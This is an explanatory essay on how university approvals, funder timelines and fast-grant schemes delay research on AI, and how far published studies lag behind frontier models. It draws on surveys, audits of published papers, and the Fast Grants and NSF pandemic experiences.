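# Slow university hiring, contracting and review in fast-moving AI research

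## The approvals between an idea and the start of research

An existential-risk centre is a research group that studies threats to humanity's survival or long-term future, including those from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Several have worked inside universities, including the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which closed in 2024. Before such a centre can start a project, a funder has to award the money, and the university has to accept it, recruit staff, approve purchases and, if the research involves people, review its ethics. These steps can take months. AI developers now replace their leading systems within months too, so researchers in this field complain about delays that historians might accept. The approvals protect public money, employees and research participants.

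### Who employs the staff and holds the money

A university research centre is usually not a separate legal entity, so the university employs its researchers, receives its grants and is legally responsible for its work. The centre normally belongs to a department or faculty, which keeps its accounts and approves its posts.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) belonged to Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy. Getting one small grant into the institute's account within the faculty took 308 emails, according to a passage from *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) that Longterm Wiki quotes. Sandberg is a former member of the institute and warns that the history is not unbiased.

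The director of a centre can rarely sign contracts either. The University of Oxford's financial regulations give authority over research contracts to the vice-chancellor, the registrar, the chief financial officer and the executive director of research services, who may delegate it. Under Oxford's *Contract management guidelines*, someone who manages a budget may still have no power to commit the department to a contract. Universities restrict signing partly for legal reasons. The University of Southampton's *Authorised Signatories for Contracts* warns staff that an outside organisation may be able to enforce a promise against the university if the employee who made it only appeared to have the authority. The warning also covers non-disclosure agreements, which involve no money.

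### One project from application to start

Suppose a centre wants to spend two years studying AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The researchers plan to watch office workers oversee agents and to record how many of the agents' mistakes the workers notice. They need two new colleagues, paid access to several AI models and about a hundred volunteers.

The first approvals come before the funder sees the application. The head of department confirms that the project has space, equipment and enough of the lead researcher's time. The university's research office checks the budget, approves the application and submits it in the university's name. The same office also negotiates research contracts and accepts awards. Applications can wait in a queue even at this stage. The *Independent Review of Research Bureaucracy* (2022), which Adam Tickell, the vice-chancellor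 of the University of Birmingham, led for the British government's business department (BEIS), asked funders to consider whether their online forms need to collect signatures one after another, since a head of department may have several statements to write.

The funder then decides, usually on the advice of reviewers. Most applications end here, as success rates are often around 20%.

If the funder says yes, it sends an award letter with conditions, and the university begins award set-up, the steps between the funder's decision to pay and the researcher's ability to spend. The research office reads the conditions and negotiates any that the university cannot accept. An authorised officer then signs the grant agreement, along with a collaboration agreement if another university is taking part. According to *Managing Research Contracts 2018*, an international benchmarking study, British universities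 tend to let less senior staff within the contracts team sign, while Australian universities more often reserve the decision for a director or senior management. Finally, the finance office opens an account for the project, with a code to which the centre can charge salaries and purchases.

With that code, the centre can request its two posts. The department approves them, and human resources grades the jobs, checks the advertisement and issues the employment contracts. If the university has a hiring freeze, a more senior committee may have to approve an exception, even though the grant covers the salaries. Someone hired from abroad may also need a visa.

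Meanwhile, the centre has to buy access to the AI models. Small orders may need only departmental approval, but at Oxford the central purchasing department has to take part in any procurement above £125,000. Information-security staff may also need to assess the supplier. Oxford's assessments expire after three years, and according to its guidelines, renewing one can take many weeks, depending on how complex the service is and how much the supplier cooperates.

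Finally, because the study observes people, an ethics committee (in the United States, an institutional review board, or IRB) has to approve it before the first volunteer takes part. The committee looks at what volunteers will be told about the study, what could harm them and what will happen to their data. By this point the centre's director has probably written much of the paperwork and sat on the interview panel, but other people have made nearly all the final decisions.

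### Handling time, waiting time and the critical path

A university lawyer might need three hours to read the grant agreement and comment on it, but if forty other agreements arrived first, the centre may wait four weeks for an answer. The three hours are handling time, when somebody is working on the file, and nearly all the rest is waiting time. A lawyer who read twice as fast would save this project an hour and a half, whereas a standard contract that needed no lawyer could save most of the month.

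British universities already have standard contracts. The Brunswick templates cover agreements between universities, and the Lambert templates cover research with companies. But BEIS found that research organisations often prefer their own documents, and that some argue at length over minor details. Universities that relied on a general legal department instead of a specialist research contracts team often reported longer delays. General lawyers were less familiar with standard research agreements, so they were more likely to dispute the terms.

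Some waiting is necessary, because a job advertisement has to stay open long enough for good candidates to find it and committee members need time to read. But a centre that wants to know which part of a delay is necessary will often find that nobody has the figures. In *Managing Research Contracts 2018*, fewer than 20% of the participating universities reported how long contracts took by subject area, member of staff or type of contract.

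How soon a study can start depends on whether the steps overlap as well as how long each one takes. In a hypothetical example, signing the grant agreement takes six weeks, recruitment twelve, buying access to the models five and ethics review eight. If each step begins only when the previous one ends, the study starts after 6 + 12 + 5 + 8 = 31 weeks. If the centre begins recruitment, purchasing and ethics review together on the day the agreement is signed, the study starts after 6 + 12 = 18 weeks, because the other two finish before recruitment does.

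In project management, the critical path is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another, and it sets the earliest possible start date. In the 18-week version, the critical path consists of the signature and recruitment, so halving the ethics review to four weeks would not bring the start forward.

Fairly minor choices can change which steps determine the start date. If the director leaves the ethics application for the new researchers to write, ethics review has to follow recruitment, and the start slips to 6 + 12 + 8 = 26 weeks. If existing staff write it instead, and the university lets the centre begin recruiting before anyone has signed the grant agreement, recruitment ends in week 12 and ethics review, which still begins after the signature, ends in week 14. In that case a faster ethics committee would bring the start forward, but by at most two weeks, because recruitment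 would still end in week 12.

Universities describe this early recruitment as starting "at risk", since the university bears the cost if the grant falls through. Some have "trusted funder" policies that allow recruitment and purchasing to begin as soon as a reliable funder announces an award. Others wait for the final contract. BEIS recommended that all universities adopt trusted funder policies, with limits that depend on the source and size of the grant. For a centre with a few regular funders, such a policy is probably one of the more useful things to ask for, because it lets work start before the contract is final and the contract can still be reviewed as carefully.

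### Which rules a centre can change

Delays have four main sources, and a centre has very different amounts of influence over them.

| Source of delay | Examples in the study of AI agents | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Visa rules for a researcher from abroad; data-protection duties towards volunteers | The legislature or a government department |
| Funder conditions | A fixed start date; limits on moving money between budget lines | The funder, sometimes on request |
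| University policy | The list of officers who may sign; the contract value at which central purchasing steps in | Senior officers and central committees |
| Local custom | A head of department who wants to read every job advertisement; a faculty that considers new posts only at a monthly meeting | The department, or the centre itself |

The categories are easy to confuse because a university usually writes its own procedure for complying with a law, and staff follow the procedure. The National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), a report on American research, describes institutions that interpret policies as strictly as possible even when a more lenient reading would also comply. It attributes this to uncertainty about the rules and fear of breaking them. BEIS found the same pattern in Britain. A researcher who is told that "the regulations" forbid something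 therefore has good reason to ask which regulation, and whether its text forbids it or only the university's reading does.

Funders can find it hard to remove delays inside universities. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR), a British public funder, began sending successful applicants a letter of intent so that universities could start setting up studies before the contract was final. Very few universities would act on the letter because of their own policies, so start dates stayed roughly the same.

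Funders also cause delays. They often leave too little time between the award letter and the official start of a project, partly because government bodies have to spend their budgets within the financial year. If the grant for the AI study had a fixed two-year term and set-up took the first 26 weeks, the centre would have 18 months left for two years' work. Wellcome, a large British charity, avoids the problem by letting projects start up to a year after the award letter.

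The National Academies argue that oversight is needed to keep volunteers safe, ensure that taxpayers' money is used properly and protect the public. They object to rules that are overlapping or inconsistent, and to low-risk work getting the same scrutiny as high-risk work. They also point to the growth in rules. About 62% of the American research regulations and policies that agencies had introduced or substantially changed since 1991 dated from 2014 to 2024. The British review offers a plausible explanation for this growth, which is that each new rule answers a real need, researchers have no power to refuse it, and nobody routinely checks the combined burden of all the rules.

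### What the surveys measured

The largest surveys of the burden come from the Federal Demonstration Partnership (FDP), in which American federal agencies and research institutions work together to reduce paperwork. The *2012 Faculty Workload Survey* (Schneider, Ness and colleagues, 2014) covered 13,453 lead researchers with federal grants, who estimated that, on average, 42% of their research time on federal projects went on meeting requirements rather than active research. A 2005 survey of 6,295 researchers produced almost the same result.

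The 42% includes 15.4 percentage points for writing proposals and 7.6 for writing reports, though people often quote it as if it were all form-filling. Administration before the award took 5.7% of research time and administration after it took 13.6%, much of the latter after a project had started. The researchers thought that more administrative help could reduce the total to about 31%, which would remove only about a quarter of the burden and give them back roughly four hours a week.

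*Faculty Workload Concerns assessed by the FDP* (Masucci, 2025) puts the administrative load at 44.3% in the 2018 survey, or about 12 hours a week. The load was heavier for research on people or animals and for projects funded by more than one agency. An existential-risk centre that studies how people use AI, with grants from several sources, might well face this heavier load. The AAU, an association of American research universities, stresses another FDP finding, that the burden comes from the sum of many requirements rather than one or two terrible ones. In 2012 the average researcher had dealt with between eight and nine kinds of administrative duty within a year.

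I would not lean on these percentages too heavily.

Only 26% of the researchers who received the 2012 survey answered it, and those with the most complaints may have been more likely to reply. Their answers are estimates from memory. They include only the time researchers themselves spent on administrative work, not staff time or waiting time. A researcher who spent two hours on an ethics form and then waited ten weeks for a decision would report two hours.

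For the British review, Tickell's team held meetings across the research system and received just over 250 responses to a public call for evidence. Individuals who responded complained about their own institutions' bureaucracy more than about any other source. People who answer a call for evidence on unnecessary bureaucracy are not a random sample, so the review is useful for identifying the kinds of delay that occur but is a poor guide to how common they are. BEIS also did not try to estimate the problem's cost, because "unnecessary" has no agreed definition.

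Most of these complaints come from researchers, and the staff who process the files see the matter differently. In September 2026 the Higher Education Policy Institute, a British think tank, published *The invisible majority*, a report on these staff by Verhamme and Britton. It draws on two surveys with 450 respondents, more than 400 of them professional and support staff, a group that includes research administrators and cleaners. Three-quarters reported sustained high work intensity, and 65% said that change and uncertainty over the past five years had affected them badly, although 60% still called their daily work good or very good. TechnologyOne, which sells software to universities, sponsored the research.

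The surveys make it plausible that overwork lengthens the wait for a contract or a job advertisement, but they cannot establish this because they covered working conditions and did not time any approvals. Respondents described unfilled vacancies, systems that made them enter the same data repeatedly, and, at one large university, a recruitment process that still ran entirely on Word documents. Verhamme and Britton also cite a trade union branch's count of 110 British institutions with redundancy or restructuring programmes in July 2026. One respondent wrote that each round of cuts made broken processes worse, and that the university had already abolished the jobs of the people who could have fixed them.

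## How far published studies fall behind current AI models

Evaluation lag is the time between the release of the AI model a study tests and the study's publication. This lag matters more when frontier models, the most capable available at a given date, improve quickly. The research group Epoch AI tracks their progress with its Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score per model. Epoch set the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). Only differences between scores are meaningful.

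The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the top score began rising about 90% faster in April 2024. Growth in a different measure, from METR, a nonprofit that tests how long a task AI systems can complete, sped up by 40% in October 2024.

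Between December 2025 and June 2026, a new model took first place on the index every four to eight weeks. Some of the gains were small. In June, Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point, well within the margin of error, and none of the models that followed in July scored higher. Still, models used to hold first place for much longer. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led for roughly a year from March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. A centre that chose the top model in spring 2023 could have spent most of a year on approvals and still tested the leading model.

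The hypothetical study of AI agents took 31 weeks to start when its steps ran one after another, and 18 weeks when steps overlapped. At 14 points a year, the frontier moves about 8 points in 31 weeks and about 5 in 18. Eight points is roughly the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart in 2025.

Delays before an experiment add to the evaluation lag only when the team has committed to a model early, for example because the purchase contract names one. If the centre chooses its model on the day testing begins, it still tests a current model but reports the results later than it could have. Delays after the experiment, such as the months in peer review, always add to the lag.

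### An audit of 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) made the broadest measurement of this lag in *Frontier Lag*. They searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of academic work, for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 on large language models, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. Of 112,303 results, 18,574 tested a named model on a practical task in a field such as medicine, law, education or programming. A language model sorted the papers and extracted the details, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

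Each paper's gap is the score of the best model publicly available on the date of the test minus the score of the best model the paper tested. Across the 12,668 papers for which this could be calculated, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the step from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.5. About 17% of the papers had a gap of zero because the researchers had tested the best model available.

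Only 18.4% of the full texts that Gringras and Salahshoor examined gave the date of testing. For the rest, they assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming a longer interval shrinks the gap between the tested model and the best one available at the time, because the best model was weaker on earlier dates.

| Assumed time from test to publication | Median gap (index points) | Growth of the gap per year |
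|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 14.84 | 6.03 |
| 90 days | 12.63 | 5.12 |
| 180 days (main analysis) | 10.45 | 4.07 |
| 270 days | 7.74 | 3.07 |
| 365 days | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The median gap is only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that state their test date and whose model has a score. This figure doesn't rely on guessed test dates, but these papers are not typical. Researchers gave a date in 28% of the medical papers and 5% of the programming papers.

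Another problem is that OpenAI has used the name "ChatGPT" for many different models. In 1,897 papers the main model was "ChatGPT" with no version, and Gringras and Salahshoor counted it as GPT-3.5, an early and weak model. They could check 189 of these papers against the full text. The researchers had tested a stronger model in 119 of them and a weaker one in none. Correcting those papers left the median gap unchanged, but most of the 1,897 remain unchecked. If every unversioned "ChatGPT" meant the strongest model that OpenAI offered under that name at the time, the median gap would fall to 2.21 points. If papers that mention an unversioned "ChatGPT" are left out, it is 7.49 points.

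The gap stays above zero under all of these assumptions, so the typical paper did test a model weaker than the best available. The size of the gap is much less certain. Estimates from about 2 to 15 points are defensible, and 10.45 comes from one reasonable set of choices.

The gap grew by an estimated 4 points or so a year, but unevenly. The median was 12.63 points for papers from 2023, 2.21 for papers from 2024 and 14.01 for papers from 2025 onwards. GPT-4 probably explains the dip. It was the most common main model in papers from 2024, and by the middle of that year the best model was still less than four points ahead of it. The gap widened again after reasoning models arrived and raised the frontier. Over the whole period, the frontier rose by about 12.5 points a year and the gap grew by about 4, so researchers moved to newer models fast enough to keep up with roughly two-thirds of the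 progress.

The use of an old model matters more when readers don't know which model was tested. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than about the model tested. A civil servant who reads that "AI" cannot do a legal task may not learn that the researchers used a cheap model from two years earlier. The audit does not establish how many conclusions would change with a better model, since nobody repeated the experiments.

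### Slow publication, small budgets and old habits

Gringras and Salahshoor mention slow publication, the cost of access and poor reporting as possible causes of the widening gap, but don't estimate how much each contributes. Their comparison of venues looks like evidence that slow publication contributes. The median gap was 12.63 points for journal articles and 2.91 for papers on arXiv, a server where researchers post work before peer review.

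The 180-day assumption probably exaggerates this contrast. Researchers often post a preprint soon after finishing the tests, so assuming the tests took place six months earlier makes the gap look too small. For an article that spent a year in peer review, the assumed test date is too late, which makes the gap look too large.

Other researchers tested a weaker model when its developer already offered a stronger one. In 4,014 papers, about a third of those with a score, a better model from the same family was available and had come out within 90 days of the tested one. Faster approvals would not have changed that choice, but a bigger budget might have. The true number is probably lower, because 2,588 of these papers are counted as testing GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was available, and many of them probably name only "ChatGPT" without a version.

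Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, examined 522,248 papers that cite large pretrained models. Across fields, the average age of the models researchers used ranged from 3.3 years at publication in linguistics and chemistry to 6.0 years in physics. By 2024, the average model that developers built was 6.9 times as large as the average model that scientists adopted. Trišović and her co-authors suggest that the cost and technical difficulty of large models explain the slow uptake.

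These scientists mostly used a model as a tool, often to analyse images, and an old tool may be good enough. They had less reason to want the newest model than someone who studies what AI can do. Even so, physicists rarely need ethics approval, and they were the furthest behind, so approvals are unlikely to be the main reason researchers use old models.

### Why medical trials test older models

Medicine is useful for studying slow research because it has both quick studies and randomised trials, which assign participants to groups by chance and usually take a year or more. For *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026) collected 11,628 records from PubMed, a database of medical literature, for January 2023 to June 2026, and could calculate an evaluation lag for 5,775 of them. The mean lag rose from about four months (1.33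 quarters) at the start of 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in the second quarter of 2026.

ChatGPT was only a few months old in early 2023, so the series starts from an unusually low point. Bin Tareaf and colleagues also calculated that the mean lag would have reached 10.92 quarters if researchers had kept to the mix of model families they used in 2023. Researchers instead switched to newer families, which offset about 56% of the upward trend.

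Randomised trials lagged further behind than most other studies. After adjusting for publication date, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that trials tested models 4.62 quarters older than ordinary empirical studies did. They attribute this gap to the models that trial designers choose rather than to how long the research takes, including recruitment and approval. The difference fell to 0.02 quarters when they compared only actively developed model families, defined as those with a new version in 2024 or later. They also found that 62% of the trials had tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints.

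But the restriction may well remove the slow trials. For example, two trials might both appear in early 2025. The first team began in early 2023, used GPT-3.5 because everybody was using it, and took two years. The second began in mid-2024 with GPT-4o and finished quickly. The restricted comparison would keep the fast trial and drop the slow one, because the GPT-3.5 family was later discontinued. Bin Tareaf and colleagues defend the restriction by arguing that discontinuation is a property of the model family, not of the study. But which family a team uses depends on when it starts, and if two trials are published at the same time, the slower team must have started earlier.

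Their way of dating models also hides delays in the remaining trials. They date each model family by the newest version available when a study appeared, regardless of which version the researchers tested. In one of their examples, a randomised trial from the second quarter of 2026 names GPT-4. They count GPT-4.1, released in spring 2025, as part of that family, so they give the trial a lag of four quarters. If the trial's researchers tested the original GPT-4, the real lag would be thirteen quarters.

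This rule is sensible for the overall trend because it guards against overstating the lag, but it does not work for comparing fast and slow research. A preprint and a trial that name the same model family and appear in the same quarter get the same lag, even if the trial took two years longer. Differences could still arise if trials favoured different families, but the restricted comparison could hardly have detected an effect of duration. It also contained only 22 trials, 11 of which named GPT-4. Bin Tareaf and colleagues accept that so few trials cannot rule out an effect of research time, though they state the conclusion more firmly in their abstract.

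Some of the lag of trials may not be real. Bin Tareaf and colleagues, like Gringras and Salahshoor, count "ChatGPT" with no version given as GPT-3.5, so a trial of GPT-4 that called it "ChatGPT" in the abstract would count as a trial of a discontinued model. Trial reports were especially likely to omit the version tested. Half identified it, compared with 83% of studies that compared several models.

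The choice of model and the length of a study are also less separate than the conclusion suggests. A team that needs two years has to choose its model about two years before publication, unless its protocol allows a replacement. Separating the two effects would require finding the date each team fixed its model and comparing that model with the others available then. For example, using GPT-3.5 was a questionable choice if the team picked it in January 2025, but if the team picked it in January 2023, the problem was slow work.

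**Neither study measured hiring, contracts or ethics review**, or recorded when a team applied for money, signed an agreement or received permission to start. The medical data provide weak evidence that ethics review is not a major cause of the lag, because observational studies, many of which need ethics approval, lagged no further behind than ordinary empirical studies. But the problems with dating the models affect that result as well.

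It is a coincidence that nine months of approvals, at 14 points a year, comes to 10.5 points, almost exactly the median gap in the audit. The audit compares each model with the best one available on the day of the test, so a team that waited nine months and then picked the newest model would have a gap of zero.

### Questions that expire and questions that last

Delay does the most damage to research on particular models. If a centre wants to know how often today's best agent makes a serious mistake, an answer about last year's agent is a poor substitute. In *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, Trišović (2026) tracked 62 language models through 108,514 papers that cite them. With each later release year, scientific use took 27% less time to peak and stayed above half its peak for 23% less time. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after about four years, while use of those released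 in 2023 peaked after about eighteen months.

The last of these figures is uncertain because the data end in 2025, so a model from 2023 has at most three yearly counts. The direction is still clear enough that a team building a two-year project around one model should expect other researchers to have moved on to other models by the end.

Much of the work at existential-risk centres does not depend on any particular model. A new release does not change whether an argument that a machine with a fixed goal would have reason to resist being switched off is sound. Nor does it make a history of how inspectors verified arms-control treaties less useful, or a statistical method for detecting when a model behaves differently under observation. A nine-month delay to such work still wastes money and frustrates people, but the results remain useful.

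Research on a lasting question can still have a deadline. For example, a paper on how to design an AI regulator is most useful before parliament votes on the bill, even if its reasoning remains sound afterwards.

Many studies contain both kinds of question. In the hypothetical study of office workers who oversee AI agents, the share of mistakes they miss depends on the agent, since a better one may make fewer mistakes but ones that are harder to spot. Findings about whether people's attention drops in the third hour, or whether a checklist helps them, probably carry over to later agents. The centre could design the experiment around these more lasting findings and test two or three generations of models to see what changes.

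A finding that a model can carry out a dangerous task usually stays relevant, because later models seldom lose abilities, but a finding that it cannot may be out of date once the next model is released. This is awkward for an existential-risk centre, because policymakers may rely longest on the reassuring results.

### Approvals as a growing share of the project

AI agents are also shortening the research itself, especially the programming. In MirrorCode, a benchmark from Epoch AI and METR, agents work alone for weeks to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. By July 2026 the best model scored 56%. Approvals are unlikely to speed up at the same rate, because they are mostly waiting time.

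Suppose that approvals take nine months and that research cannot begin until they are complete. This figure is illustrative, not a measured average.

| Approvals | Research | Total | Share of time spent on approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 12 months | 21 months | 43% |
| 9 months | 6 months | 15 months | 60% |
| 9 months | 3 months | 12 months | 75% |

Halving the research from twelve months to six shortens the whole project by only 29%. Even if AI agents could do all the research overnight, the centre would still wait nine months for approvals. Shortening the approvals therefore matters more as the research gets faster. Halving them would save 21% of the total time if the research takes twelve months, and 30% if it takes six.

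The calculation overstates the problem for some projects. Researchers can write and test their software on invented data while they wait, which leaves less to do afterward, and AI agents make this easier. Experiments on people will not speed up as much as programming, because volunteers still need time to take part. But for a small project that needs only a computer and access to a model, approvals could easily take longer than the research.

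The gap between published research and the best models would also narrow if AI developers slowed down, as some people proposed in 2026. If the top score rose by 7 points a year instead of 14, a nine-month wait would mean about 5 points of progress instead of 10.5. The gap was small in papers from 2024, which followed a period of slow improvement in the best models, and this suggests that a slowdown could make a real difference. A slowdown would not help researchers who use old models to save money.

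## Fast grants and what they speed up

The 31-week and 18-week timetables for the study of AI agents both begin after the funder approves the grant. Approval often takes longer than either timetable. A fast grant has a short application and a decision within days or a few weeks, so it can remove most of this wait, but the university's steps still follow.

### How long ordinary decisions take

The National Science Foundation (NSF) is the main public funder of computer science at American universities. It tries to tell applicants within six months whether it will fund them. In February 2026 its chief management officer told the agency's governing board that NSF aimed to do so for 75% of applicants (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). NSF then had 65% as many staff as a year earlier.

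At least one university has longer waits. An official there told the AAU that the university's pending NSF proposals had waited 207 days on average and successful ones 395 (Agarwal, 2026, *NSF Is Making Fewer Grants, Threatening the Future of Scientific Discovery*). The 207 days understate the full wait because those proposals were still in the queue. At 14 index points a year, the best AI models improve by about 15 points in 395 days.

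NSF is also making fewer grants. By mid-September 2026, about two weeks before the end of its financial year, it had made 6,200, compared with 8,600 at the same point in 2025 and more than 10,000 in each of the four years before that (Quinn, 2026, *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds*). Only 2,179 of the 2026 grants had gone out by 5 July, so about two-thirds went out in the following ten or eleven weeks. A researcher whose proposal did well in a winter review could easily have waited until August for the money.

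The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has a longer process. A panel of scientists reviews each application, and then an advisory council reviews it again. At NIAID, the NIH institute for infectious diseases, the full council meets about seven months after the application deadline, though some applications qualify for a faster council review at about five months (NIAID, *Timeline for Assignment, Review, and Council*). Applications that succeed on the first attempt typically lead to an award 8 to 20 months after the deadline (NIAID, *Timelines & Due Dates*). Unsuccessful applicants may wait even longer for a formal answer, because NIH generally sends them an automated message about 14 months after the council date (NIH, 2026), which at NIAID would be about 21 months after the deadline.

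UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, sets a separate timetable for each funding call, so there is no single figure for comparison. During the pandemic, it offered fast-track grants for exceptional, time-sensitive COVID-19 proposals, while many other COVID-19 proposals went through the usual process (UKRI, 2023).

Private funders of AI-safety research promise quicker answers. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million for technical research, in grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants first sent 300 words, and the foundation expected to reply within two weeks. It invited promising applicants to submit a full proposal and aimed to decide within roughly two months of receiving it. A team that took two weeks to write the full proposal could expect an answer about three months after its first message.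 The foundation hoped to decide faster on some requests for research expenses, such as access to AI models.

These are promised times, and funders rarely publish the actual ones. Open Philanthropy warned that anyone who applied after the deadline of 15 April 2025 would wait longer for a first reply, because most of its staff had moved on to later stages of the call. The foundation has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its later *Request for Proposals* on AI for forecasting and sound reasoning closed on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, it announced that it was winding down the fund behind the call. It continued to evaluate the proposals but expected to support fewer projects than planned.

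For a centre, a reliable date for a grant decision may be more useful than an early one. If the director knows that the decision will come in week 12, existing staff can draft the ethics application and find candidates for the new posts by then. If it could come at any time between week 4 and week 30, good candidates will probably take other jobs.

### How the 2020 scheme worked

In March 2020, American scientists who wanted to work on COVID-19 were waiting to hear whether they could use their existing federal grants for it. The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, came up with Fast Grants in a five-minute call, according to *Quick grants from tech billionaires aim to speed up science research* (Stiffman, 2023). They and the bioengineer Patrick Hsu later described the scheme in *What We Learned Doing Fast Grants* (2021), an essay for the website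 of the venture-capital firm a16z.

Fast Grants opened about ten days after its founders had the idea, partly because the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, agreed to host it. Mercatus already ran another programme of quick grants, so much of what Fast Grants needed was in place. Mercatus charged less than 3% in overhead. Fast Grants ran from inside a university, though it is often held up as an alternative to universities.

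The application form took less than half an hour to complete. Only scientists who led their own research and already worked on COVID-19 could apply, and the work had to be able to help with the pandemic within six months, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Fast Money*. The founders expected a few hundred applications at most. They received 4,000 in the first week and more than 6,000 in total.

Twenty reviewers, mostly early-career scientists from leading universities and laboratories, scored the applications using custom software. Every funded application had at least three readers. They did not have to agree, because the founders wanted projects that one or two reviewers strongly supported. Funders sometimes call this a champion model, in contrast to a consensus model, which tends to favour proposals that nobody dislikes.

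The founders aimed to decide within 48 hours and pay a few days later. They met the 48-hour target in the first round, but later rounds took up to two weeks, often because reviewers had to check earlier results. Jonathan Maguire, who studies children's health at the University of Toronto, applied on 6 April 2020, learned on 16 April that he had succeeded and received the money on 20 April (Borthwick, 2022, *A philanthropy-backed experiment in fast, flexible funding for COVID-19 delivered results*). His decision took ten days, longer than the target, but NIH would normally have taken many months.

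Grants ranged from $10,000 to $500,000. Recipients had to post their papers publicly before peer review and send a one-paragraph update each month. They could move the money to any other COVID-19 research. By January 2022 the scheme had given more than $50 million to over 260 projects, an average of about $190,000 each.

The founders estimate that each reviewer worked for perhaps 20 to 40 hours. Across 6,000 applications, that averages four to eight minutes of reviewers' time each. Successful applications received more, so many of the others must have received very little. About 4% of applications succeeded, compared with the roughly 20% that is common elsewhere.

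The short application form made these odds tolerable. If 6,000 people each spent half an hour applying, they spent 3,000 hours in total, or about 12 hours per grant awarded. By comparison, if an ordinary proposal takes 100 hours and one in five succeeds, applicants spend 500 hours per grant.

Fast Grants sped up funding but not the approvals and other steps that followed. It paid for several American trials of existing drugs, but the founders were disappointed that very few of these trials took place. They mostly blame slow ethics boards and other university committees. Laboratory work that needed few new approvals gained the most. Similarly, at an existential-risk centre, a fast grant would probably help a researcher already on staff who needs only access to a model much more than a project that has to hire two people and recruit a hundred volunteers.

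### What the recipients said

In 2021 the founders asked recipients how much the money had helped. In response, 32% said it had sped up their work by a few months, and 64% said the work would not have happened without it. Supporters often cite the 64% figure as proof that fast funding works.

The essay does not report how many recipients answered or the response rate. If only half replied, the share of all recipients who would have given the second answer could be anywhere from 32% to 82%, depending on what the others would have said.

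Even a complete set of answers would not show what would have happened without the grants. A recipient who says that the work depended on the grant is guessing, and might have found money elsewhere a month later. Recipients also had reasons to answer generously, since they were grateful and the people asking might fund them again. And if one laboratory had not done a study, a rival might have, in which case the grant changed who made the discovery but not whether anyone did.

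Some individual answers are more convincing than the percentages because the recipients explained why other money was unavailable. John Bell, a cancer researcher in Ottawa, used his grant to turn cancer-fighting viruses into a possible vaccine, and told Borthwick that he could not have used his cancer funding for this. Both he and Maguire later won grants from Canada's public health-research funder. The early money may have produced the results that persuaded the public funder, or the projects may have been good enough to win public money later anyway. Either way, the fast grant probably saved time.

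The scheme had rejected more than 5,700 applications, so the founders could have built a comparison group from those that narrowly missed out. If 40% of these teams had gone ahead within six months using other money, at least a similar share of the funded projects would probably have done so without the grants. The founders concede that most recipients might well have raised the money eventually, and their best guess is that the scheme sped up some important work by perhaps six months. That estimate is more plausible than the claim that nearly two-thirds of the work depended on the grants.

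### Peer review and the law

The pandemic also allowed a comparison between the NSF and the NIH, two public funders that faced the same emergency under different laws. *How the NSF Moved Faster than the NIH During COVID-19* (2023), from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, counted the grants whose titles or descriptions mentioned the pandemic.

| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Opened to pandemic proposals | April 2020 | February 2020 |
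| Month with the most pandemic grants | May 2020 | September 2020 |
| Pandemic spending in 2020 | About $140 million | About ten times as much |
| Law on outside review | NSF may skip it for certain kinds of grant | NIH must use it for most grants |

NSF's pandemic grants peaked a month after its call for proposals, while NIH's took about seven months to peak and roughly followed its usual annual cycle. Almost all of NSF's came from two existing programmes, RAPID for urgent work and EAGER for untested ideas. NSF staff can approve these grants without outside reviewers, and the money usually arrives in less than a month, compared with 9 to 12 months for a typical federal science grant.

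Outside review is slow mainly because of the wait for reviewers to respond. An NSF staff member can ask a colleague about a proposal and get an answer the same day, but outside reviewers have other jobs, live in different time zones and receive little or no pay. A panel usually has to wait for its slowest member.

But the law explains only part of the difference. NIH also ran RADx-Tech, which paid companies to expand production of COVID-19 tests. It kept outside review, yet successful applicants received money after 35 days on average. Reviewers worked 40-hour weeks for little or no pay, helped applicants fill gaps in their applications and dealt with a small group of similar projects. *Covid-19—a new disease has forced a rethink* (Watt, 2020) reports that British funders also kept peer review for two early pandemic funding calls, though the government's chief medical officer made the final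 decisions. Peer review can therefore be fast if reviewers set aside time for it, though few would work like that every year.

NSF's 800 or so pandemic grants were also small, averaging about $175,000, and an agency can reasonably spend less time reviewing a grant of that size than a clinical trial that costs millions. IFP points to successes among the NSF grants, including the Johns Hopkins website that tracked COVID-19 cases. These examples show that quick review can find good projects, but not how many poor ones it approved, and IFP acknowledges that they are not conclusive.

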